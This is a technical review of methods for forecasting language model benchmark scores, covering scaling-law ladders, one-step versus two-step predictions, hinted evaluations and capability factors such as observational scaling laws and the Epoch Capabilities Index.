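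Researchers can test language models on far more questions than they can ask people. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with four models from 2024 in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Asking the models to split the event into parts, the period into intervals or the problem into estimable components made no significant difference. Asking them to start from a prior probability and update it step by step with Bayes' rule made forecasts considerably worse, raising the score by 0.030 when typical scores were near 0.21. In a second study, a prompt written by expert forecasters, which asked for the odds conditional on several related statements, raised the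 score by 0.023.

A later experiment was more favorable to breaking questions into parts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 real questions, then had GPT-5 research and forecast each subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecasts with access to this material, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions. However, it also had more research to draw on, most of it gathered two days later. The final model was free to ignore the subforecasts, so the result doesn't show that a fixed formula for combining them would have helped.

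*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same evidence, so differences in research could not affect the comparison. In the first method, a language model read all the evidence and gave a forecast. In the second, the model judged each piece of evidence separately, and ordinary code combined the judgments by Bayes' rule after discarding items that shared a source. The second method did better on most measures, on a benchmark that mixed forecasting with questions about looking up information. The Bayesian prompt that had failed in 2025 had the model do the whole calculation in a single answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggested in 1975 that people should supply the numbers and a computer should combine them.

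### Whether the parts of an AI forecast are easier

Most participants in these experiments were students or other lay people answering almanac questions from memory, whereas AI forecasters fit curves to data. The closest human experiment to that task involved extending time series. According to a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, Edmundson found in 1990 that people extrapolated a series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. All three parts came from the series itself, so the experiment has little bearing on whether adding an outside variable such as compute would help.

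The large gains from breaking up estimates of huge numbers probably don't carry over to benchmark scores, because scores are bounded and a forecaster who has seen last year's scores already has a good sense of the size of the next ones. The condition that the parts be easier to estimate than the target should still apply.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest deciding whether to break an estimate into parts by comparing how much people disagree about the parts, the target and the recombined estimate, and answering directly if the direct estimates agree best. This rule fails in one case in their own data, where direct guesses about car accidents agreed more closely than the estimates from parts but had an average error 50 times as large. AI forecasters don't have to rely on agreement, because they can measure the errors on models left out of the fit.

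A developer that has fixed the size of its next training run knows the compute exactly and can predict the loss closely from a ladder of smaller models. Both are then easier to estimate than the score itself, though the relationship between loss and score can still be hard to fit.

An outsider forecasting the best score a year from now is in a worse position. Suppose compute in the invented chain that predicted 54% could grow by 1.5 to 5 times over the year. The predicted score then ranges from 44% to 67%, even if every other link is perfect. If extending past scores usually comes within 5 points, the outsider has no reason to switch to the chain. The outsider usually can't check the loss either.

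Algorithmic progress is the hardest part to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Researchers infer it by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance, which requires good records of both compute and performance. An outsider who includes algorithmic progress in a forecast of next year's score may be repeating the mistake of the immigrants question by adding a part that is no better known than the total.

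## Training experiments that compare two-step and one-step predictions

A developer who has trained small models of increasing size can predict a larger model's score in one step or two, then train the larger model to check the prediction. Three teams published such comparisons between 2024 and 2026. One found two steps far more accurate, another found one step more accurate, and the third found that both failed badly until the small models were given hints.

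### How a ladder prediction works

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the benchmark scores of two models from OLMo 2, an open family of language models. One has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

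They first trained sixteen small models with the same basic architecture and mixture of text as the targets. They trained each of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The sixteen runs together used $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about 1% of what the two targets used.

The next job was to predict the loss on each benchmark. For a multiple-choice question, this task loss measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, per byte of text. The researchers fitted it to the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

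$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Size and data have separate terms here, so the formula can distinguish two models that used the same compute in different ways. A sigmoid then converts task loss into accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

The parameter $b$ is the accuracy at very low loss, and $a$ is negative, so accuracy falls towards $a+b$ as the loss rises. Partly trained models also have a loss and a score, so the researchers could fit this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies saved during training). To predict a target model's score, they put its $N$ and $D$ into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

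On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects, the published coefficients give

$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45, \qquad \text{Acc} = 1.00 - \frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83(L-0.62)}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the size term is about 0.21 and the data term 0.09, so the loss is 0.75 and the predicted accuracy about 52%. The model scored about 49%, and the researchers' own prediction, which used unrounded coefficients, was within 0.6 points of that. Rounding the exponents to two decimal places is enough to explain the difference between the two predictions, so researchers using a ladder have to estimate the exponents very precisely.

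Meta's Llama 3 forecast had used the same two steps on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta's team first had to find the best balance of model size and data at each compute budget. Bhagia and colleagues skipped that search. They estimated that earlier methods used 5% or more of the target model's compute.

### What went wrong in each link

Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the two-step predictions missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predictions for MMLU and three tests of common sense came within about 2 points, but those for ARC-Challenge missed by more than 10 points on both targets. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, they missed by 8 and 10 points.

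Much of the error in the ARC predictions came from the first step, which predicts the loss. On ARC-Easy, the predicted loss was 13% too high for the smaller target model and 16% too high for the larger one. When the researchers put the smaller model's actual loss into the sigmoid, the relative error in its predicted ARC-Easy score fell from 9.4% to 4.5%, and the ARC-Challenge error fell from 16.9% to 7.6%.

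Bhagia and colleagues also tried two other intermediates. One was ordinary loss on a collection of web text. Its prediction errors averaged about 2.0 and 3.5 points over the eight benchmarks, lower than those for task loss. They still recommend task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with more than 10,000 questions each, where chance affects scores least. They add that the web text may resemble some of these benchmarks, and that its loss might not work as well for a new task from another field.

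The other intermediate also included the probabilities the model gave to the wrong answers. A model gets a question right by giving the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and this measure did predict accuracy slightly better once its true value was known. But it was harder to predict from size and data, and the overall errors rose to just over 5 points. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy goes from chance to 83% as the measure falls only from 0.69 to 0.65. A good intermediate has to be both easy to predict and informative about the score, and a gain in one can be outweighed by a loss in the other.

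Developers can't rely much on fluctuations in task loss to tell them in advance which predictions to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of a large ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, including two left out of the main results as too noisy, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the loss-to-accuracy link for the smaller target. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, which has by far the most noise and the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

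### The same ladder in one step

Substituting the loss formula into the sigmoid gives a formula that goes straight from size and data to accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(N,D) = b + \frac{a}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E\right)\right)}$$

The one-step function has seven free parameters, because the others absorb $k$ and $L_0$. When Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to the final scores of their sixteen models, its average error was more than 30 points for both targets.

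That average is misleading about a typical benchmark. One-step prediction was less accurate than two-step prediction on only four of the eight: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. For the overall average to exceed 30, the one-step errors on those four must have averaged more than 55 points, when the smaller target's actual scores on them ranged from about 49% to 74%. The fits had failed completely, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve didn't change with model size at all.

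The two methods used different amounts of data but the same mathematical shape, so the shape can't explain the difference in their results. The two-step method fitted the four parameters of its sigmoid to 1,400 checkpoints, plus an invented point that fixed accuracy at 100% when loss is zero. The one-step formula had seven parameters and sixteen points. It couldn't use unfinished runs, because their learning rate (the size of the adjustments at each training step) hasn't yet come down, which leaves their loss higher than a completed run on the same text would reach. Theory favors the two-step method in this case, because one of its steps has far more usable data than the one-step prediction does.

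### A law with two parameters

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested the one-step method under much better conditions. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and measured them on twelve benchmarks. For the main comparison, they held training at 20 tokens per parameter, which left compute as the only input. Their law models the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute, with just two parameters per benchmark.

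They fitted it to runs between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then predicted the scores of larger runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared it with a more flexible one-step formula, a "broken" power law whose slope can change once. For the two-step versions, they predicted the loss on the correct answer from compute, then converted it to accuracy with either a straight line or the sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues used.

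| Method | Mean relative error on larger models | Mean error in points | $R^2$ on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, power law | 2.0% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| One step, broken power law | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two steps, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two steps, sigmoid | 6.4% | 4.7 | 0.974 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for. Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-step versions often fitted the smaller runs better but still extrapolated worse, which they attribute to the compounding of errors described earlier. On average, however, both two-step versions fitted the smaller runs worse than either one-step formula did. The claim may hold on individual benchmarks such as ARC-Challenge, where they cite a two-step fit that beat the broken power law on the smaller runs and then extrapolated badly. But if the two-step versions usually fitted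 worse, compounding may not fully explain why they extrapolated worse.

The comparison is also weak evidence about maths or code, because the one-step averages match the results for exactly five of the twelve benchmarks, all of them multiple-choice tests of science or common sense. Over all twelve, the power law's mean relative error was 4.7%. It was 9.7% on GSM8K's maths problems and 13.4% on a programming test called LBPP, though the absolute error on LBPP was only 1.5 points because scores were low.

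### Why the two results differ

The two teams' two-step errors are almost the same, at about 4 points for Bhagia and colleagues and about 4.5 for Krajewski and colleagues. The studies differ mainly in their one-step errors, which were more than 30 points in one and 1.5 in the other.

| | OLMo ladder | Apple runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs behind the one-step fit | 16 | dozens |
| Parameters in the one-step fit | 7 | 2 |
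| Inputs | model size and tokens | compute, at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter |
| Target's compute relative to the largest run in the fit | about 80 and 200 times | at most 6.7 times |
| Runs near chance | kept | dropped if less than 5 points above chance |

The likeliest explanation is that sixteen runs were too few for seven parameters. Krajewski and colleagues partly tested this. Their broken power law has six parameters and still predicted well, so a flexible one-step formula can work when there are enough runs. They also fitted a version that takes the same inputs as the OLMo formula:

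$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This formula has four parameters, and it missed by 1.8 points on average when the team held out both the largest runs and those with the most tokens per parameter. The same formula might have fixed the one-step forecast for OLMo, but this is an inference, since neither team tried the other's one-step formula on its own runs.

The length of the extrapolation is a weaker explanation. Krajewski and colleagues tested it by refitting their laws to smaller and smaller runs, down to a cutoff of $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, about 600 times less than their largest run used. They counted a prediction as successful if its relative error was below 10%. Extrapolating further did not reverse the ranking. The two-parameter law performed best, and the two-step versions needed much larger runs to become reliable.

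Two-step forecasts become less accurate as the compute gap between the ladder and the target model grows. When Bhagia and colleagues cut their ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the smaller target's, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They also used the full ladder to predict a 32-billion-parameter model trained with nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Errors were higher overall, but stayed within 3 points on three benchmarks with little noise.

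The OLMo targets' training data could also have hurt the one-step fit. The targets were trained on roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, well beyond the ladder's maximum of 200, so the formula had to extrapolate to a higher ratio of data to model size as well as to a larger scale. Nobody has tested how much this mattered.

The scores' closeness to chance may also have contributed. The MMLU formulas above imply a score of about 27% for the smallest OLMo ladder model, just above the 25% expected from guessing, and about 39% for the largest. Krajewski and colleagues would have excluded the smallest model from their fit. Scores in such a narrow range provide little information for a one-step fit, while the loss is still falling clearly. This explanation is also an inference.

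Both methods also depend on how well the small models were trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the relation between size, data and loss from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a scaling law was visible but imprecise, and it extrapolated accurately only with 256.

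Larger models were less sensitive to tuning. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations of training settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. If the smallest models in a series are badly tuned and the larger ones are not, improvement with scale looks faster than it is. Adding more small runs without tuning them would not fix this.

### Small models that score almost zero

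Bhagia and colleagues avoided much of the problem of chance scores by computing the loss of each full answer separately and counting the lowest as the model's choice. The more usual format lists all the answers in the prompt and asks for a letter, and models score at chance in that format until they reach several billion parameters. To predict letter-format MMLU scores, the researchers had to fit the link between loss and accuracy to early checkpoints of the target models themselves. The predictions came within half a point, but for the smaller target they required about half of the full training run.

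Small models can all score near zero on a hard benchmark without answer options. On the Delphi ladder, every model below $10^{22}$ FLOP got between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems right, and the largest, at $10^{23}$ FLOP, got 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid directly from compute to accuracy. Its prediction was 13 points too low when they used models of up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, and 12 points too low when they included models up to $10^{22}$. Their two-step forecast, described earlier, predicted almost zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

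Will Held introduced the ladder in May 2026 in a post titled *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300× past the fit*. He forecast the largest model's accuracy by fitting the second link to the eleven stronger outside models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this approach and found it fragile, because small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in the predicted accuracy.

van Adrichem and colleagues instead made the benchmark easier by degrees. They gave each model help with a problem and called the amount of help the hint level $H$, with $H = 0$ meaning the original benchmark. They did this in three ways:

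- Truncation shows the model the beginning of a worked solution. At $H = 0.4$, it sees the first 40%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. At $H = 0.4$, 60% are hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. The teacher sees the solution, and the method adds its scores for each possible next token, multiplied by $H$, to the small model's own scores.

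Hints separate models that are indistinguishable without them. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly both with more help and with more compute, so the researchers fitted one surface to all the results:

$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\big(F,\; \ell + (A-\ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

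In this formula, $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, $F$ is the flat score of models too weak to make progress, and $\ell$ and $A$ are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits. Compute and hints add up inside the sigmoid, so one can substitute for the other at a constant rate. If $\beta_1$ were 2 and $\beta_2$ were 10, raising the hint level by 0.2 would help as much as multiplying compute by ten. To forecast the original benchmark, the researchers use the large model's compute and set $H$ to zero.

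With logit mixing, a surface fitted to models of at most $10^{20}$ FLOP predicted the largest model's 25.9% to within 3 points. Over nine forecasts that started from different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. These errors were low partly because the researchers had added two compute budgets and retrained models at most of the existing budgets from different random starting points. With only the original run at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points. This figure is fairer to compare with the two-step chain's 16 to 24 points, since van Adrichem and colleagues tested the chain on the original runs. Hints still helped, but much of the final accuracy came from averaging out differences between training runs.

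The method also worked on four families of released models, where the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking and used parameter count as the measure of scale. The median error across these families and Delphi was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard one-step sigmoid. When fitted to just two small Qwen2.5 models, the standard sigmoid predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on a set of competition maths problems. That model actually scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

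Some kinds of help don't improve a forecast at all. Suppose a test simply gives the model the right answer with probability $H$. Its accuracy becomes

$$\text{Acc}(M,H) = H + (1-H)\,\text{Acc}(M,0)$$

Hints of this kind raise scores, but two models that both scored zero without hints still score the same as each other at every hint level. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such hints can't improve on the best forecast from the original scores. A hint is useful only if a slightly better model can make slightly better use of it. This requirement also limits hints in practice, because the weaker Delphi models scored at most 12% under truncation even when they saw the whole solution except the final answer.

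Another way to lift a near-zero score is to let the model try each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law to such scores on HumanEval, a programming test, using compute and the number of attempts as inputs. Its predictions were off by 2.8 points for larger models and larger numbers of attempts. On most of the ladders van Adrichem and colleagues studied, forecasts using repeated attempts were better than the standard forecast but worse than those using hints.

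A hinted forecast predicts accuracy directly from compute and hint level, without first modelling the loss, so it is a one-step fit with more informative data. The OLMo ladder's two-step method also gained its advantage from more data, which came from unfinished training runs. In both cases, the extra observations showed how accuracy changes, and they seem to have mattered more than the number of steps.

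### Benchmarks that don't follow the loss

All of these methods assume that scores rise in an orderly way as models improve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on results that another team had published for 46 tasks. They asked whether each score followed

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is the loss on general text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On some of the others, scores got worse as loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others were too noisy to predict or showed no trend.

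The 39% figure is too pessimistic for the chains in this section because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if a sigmoid fit it better than their formula, and Bhagia and colleagues use a sigmoid. Lourie and colleagues also examined only the link from loss to score. Within one ladder, loss falls steadily as compute rises, so a score that changes irregularly with loss will also change irregularly with compute, and switching to a one-step fit wouldn't help.

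Small changes in a test can make a trend appear or disappear. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with loss in one set of published results and improved cleanly in another, which offered a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a test made up of yes/no questions, had no trend in the second set of results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend emerged in the first set, where the range was wider.

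Two-step forecasts have an extra weakness when a developer is choosing between training datasets, because the result can depend on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The first collection looked better when the models had equal loss on one kind of text, but the second looked better when they had equal loss on computer code. A one-step fit doesn't require choosing a text for measuring loss, because it compares the collections at equal compute.

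The error rates from the ladder experiments probably make both methods look more accurate than they are, because the researchers mostly chose benchmarks and runs that showed a trend. Bhagia and colleagues excluded Winogrande and BoolQ from their main results because those benchmarks were noisy, and Krajewski and colleagues ignored scores near chance.

Part of the irregularity comes from mixing easy and hard questions in one score. Krajewski and colleagues suggest dividing benchmarks by difficulty to find which parts are predictable. In their MMLU results, accuracy on the sociology questions tracked the overall score almost perfectly across models, while accuracy on professional law didn't track it at all.

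Suppose 60% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 40% are hard, and accuracy on each group follows its own sigmoid. Models get half of the easy questions right at $10^{20}$ FLOP and half of the hard ones at $10^{24}$. If both sigmoids have a steepness of 2 per tenfold increase in compute, the total score is 53% at $10^{21}$ FLOP and 60% at $10^{22}$, the largest training run in the ladder. A forecaster who fits a single curve with a free upper limit would conclude that scores are levelling off at about 60%, when in fact they reach 95% at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

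Separating the groups would show that the largest models in the ladder answer nearly all the easy questions correctly but very few of the hard ones. It wouldn't be enough to forecast scores on the hard group, which are still close to zero at $10^{22}$ FLOP. The forecaster would also need hints, or stronger models trained by someone else.

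## Capability factors estimated from public benchmark scores

Developers have released hundreds of models that outsiders can test, many much stronger than any a researcher could afford to train for a ladder. Their results are hard to pool because their training recipes differ. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, changing only the proportions of web pages, code, maths and other material. At equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so no single curve from compute to score can fit both. Forecasters can instead build a common scale from the benchmark scores.

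### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component, and a model's value on it serves as its latent capability factor. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

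The first component's share of the variance measures how much of the table one number per model can reproduce. If each of $K$ benchmarks has the same variance and every pair correlates at $r$, where $r$ is not negative, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With eight unrelated benchmarks it is 12.5%. It reaches 80% when the correlations are about 0.77.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's series of models at several sizes. It used eight benchmarks, covering exam questions, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks,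 the second emphasises maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues connect these factors to compute and to harder tasks with three approximate equations, which they write for error rates but which work the same way for scores. Let $S_m$ be the list of factor values for model $m$. The model's score on each ordinary benchmark $i$ is a weighted sum of its factors:

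$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

Its score on a harder task is a sigmoid of another weighted sum:

$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

Within a family $f$, the factors rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The slope $\theta_f$ and the starting level $\nu_f$ differ between families and describe how efficiently each recipe turns compute into capability. For the first factor, the straight line explains more than 90% of the variance within each family. Many families have only three to five models, and a line easily fits so few points, so this is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it would be with more models.

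An invented example with one factor, $S$, and two model families shows how the equations work together. In family A, $S = \log_{10} C - 22$, and in the more efficient family B, $S = \log_{10} C - 21.5$. A model's average on easy benchmarks is $40 + 20S$ percent, and its score on a hard task is $\sigma(2(S-2))$.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Factor | Easy benchmarks | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
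| A, small | $10^{22}$ | 0 | 40% | 2% |
| A, large | $10^{23}$ | 1.0 | 60% | 12% |
| B, small | $10^{22}$ | 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| B, large | $10^{23}$ | 1.5 | 70% | 27% |

A third developer releases a model without disclosing its compute. The model averages 84% on the easy benchmarks, so its factor is 2.2 and its predicted score on the hard task is 60%. The forecaster didn't need compute figures for this model or the other four, because compute appears only in the family equation.

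A model that hasn't been trained yet has no scores on the easy benchmarks, so the forecaster has to predict its factor another way. If both families plan runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the family equation gives factors of 2.0 and 2.5, which imply scores of 50% and 73%. A forecaster who doesn't know the plans could instead extend the trend in the best factor over time. If the best factor is now 2.2 and rises by 0.8 a year, it will be 3.0 next year, which implies a score of 88%. The best model would then score 100% on the easy benchmarks, so they could no longer measure progress.

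Ruan and colleagues used the compute-free route to predict GPT-4's performance on two tests of AI agents from weaker models' results and GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a prediction from one kind of task to another. Their charts can mislead because the horizontal axes are in FLOP. The figures are the factors converted into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match each model. If the factors were converted into family A's compute in the same way, the larger B model would appear at $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, although its developer used $10^{23}$.

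Compute may also predict some factors much better than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* analyzes the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and reports that the highest values of the first component rise clearly with compute, while those of the second and third hardly rise. A forecaster who knew next year's compute could then predict how capable models would be in general, but not their particular strengths.

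### Sloth: several skills and one slope

The invented families have the same slope, so a single model from family B is enough to locate its line. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, make this assumption about real families, whereas Ruan and colleagues let each family have its own slope. With $N$ for parameters and $D$ for training tokens, skill $k$ of a model in family $f$ is

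$$S_{fk} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N\,\log D$$

Only $\alpha_{fk}$, the family's efficiency at that skill, differs between families. It absorbs everything peculiar to the recipe, such as data quality and the training that follows pretraining. The last term lets the benefit of more data depend on the model's size. Economists use equations of this form to compare how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. The score on benchmark $j$ is then

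$$\text{score}_{fj} = \gamma_j + (1-\gamma_j)\,\sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_k \lambda_{jk}S_{fk}\Big)$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the score from guessing and $\lambda_{jk}$ is the weight of skill $k$ in that benchmark. In a more flexible version, a small neural network replaces the sigmoid.

Pooling requires much less data. With twelve benchmarks and three skills, a new family adds three unknown numbers, compared with 24 if it had a separate intercept and slope on every benchmark. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted Sloth to 30 families and tested it by hiding all but the smallest model of a family. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark separately.

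The three skills are named after the benchmarks that depend on them most. Reasoning, which covers maths and advanced science questions, grows mainly with the number of parameters. Knowledge responds strongly to both parameters and training tokens. Instruction following improves much more with instruction tuning than with a larger model or more training text, so a forecast from pretraining compute alone would miss most of the change. These descriptions depend partly on the choice of three skills. With two, instruction following merges into the others, and with four, its relation to model size and tokens no longer holds.

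Sloth can also forecast an untrained model's score on a task outside the original table. The forecaster uses released models to fit a curve from skills to scores on that task, then enters the skills Sloth predicts from the planned model's parameter count and training tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues did this for Llama 3 70B on the programming test HumanEval without using that model in either fit. The method usually needs at least one released model from the same family, so it is less useful for a developer's first model or a new training recipe.

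A capability factor estimated only from benchmark scores may still mostly measure compute. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in tables of benchmark scores largely reflects model size. Kearns's alternative model predicts skills from size and scores from skills, and allows for measurement error. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it removed the dominant factor and predicted benchmarks left out of the fit better than an observational scaling law did. If Kearns is right, a slowdown in scaling would also slow the factor's growth, even though the factor's equation doesn't include compute.

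### How Epoch AI stitches benchmarks together

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their table, but about four-fifths of the scores are missing from the data that Ho and colleagues collected. Ho and colleagues model each score as $\sigma(a_b(\theta_m - d_b))$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. This formula can be fitted despite the gaps because it places models and benchmarks on one scale.

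Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, which puts it 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the second's on the capability scale. The second benchmark is therefore 20 points harder. Model Q took only the first and scored 50%, and model R took only the second and scored 73%. R is then 30 points more capable than Q, even though they share no benchmark. The actual fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

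Scores determine only relative positions on this scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise of 14 points a year is therefore 70% of the gap between those two models. Their scores have no margin of error, and every other model's interval is relative to them. In the Epoch AI data, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini is 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of growth at the recent rate.

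Benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues chose the parameters that minimised the squared errors in the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The current index, which Epoch AI's *Overview* says draws on 41 benchmarks, uses Bayesian estimation and produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. It assumes that scores scatter around the curve with standard deviation

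$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at 50%. At an expected 95% the scatter is less than half as large. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The method assumes that one number describes each model and that every benchmark follows an S-curve from 0% to 100%. But guessing raises the minimum score on some tests above 0%, and errors in the answer keys lower the maximum score on others below 100%. Ho and colleagues also say the fit probably overstates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The weighting is partly arbitrary too, because splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence.

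Ho and colleagues checked the factor against time horizons, which were not among its inputs. They used about 60% of the models with both measures to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from the factor. The line accounted for 85% of the variance in the remaining models, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. They picked the held-out models at random, so the result is stronger evidence that the factor can predict horizons for existing models than for future ones.

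The three methods need compute at different points:

| | To estimate the factors | To predict another task for a released model | To forecast an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores only | Scores only | Compute and the family's line |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Scores, parameters and tokens | Parameters, tokens and family | Parameters, tokens and usually one model from the family |
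| Ho and colleagues | Scores only | Scores only | A date, or something else that predicts the factor |

### Uneven skills behind one number

A model that specialises in coding and one that specialises in maths can have the same general factor. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than their factor implied on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that several scored lower than implied on GeoBench, which uses images.

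Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single factor leaves out. In a principal component analysis of the index's data, the first component explained only about half the variance. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline statistical significance, if they were strong at agentic tasks but weak at vision and maths. The paper calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models.

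Benchmark scores correlate not much more strongly within categories than between them, which supports using a single number. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. A forecaster interested in one field can use a narrower index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. These indices can't show whether maths is improving faster than everything else, because the method scales each to the general index. A forecaster would need the maths scores themselves to answer that question.

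### How many factors, and whether they last

Recent studies disagree on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor, which explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds eight, using 60 models and 44 tasks that include summarisation, dialogue and legal questions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates skills from models' observable features, much as Sloth does, and reports patterns that vary between skills and model families rather than one aggregate law.

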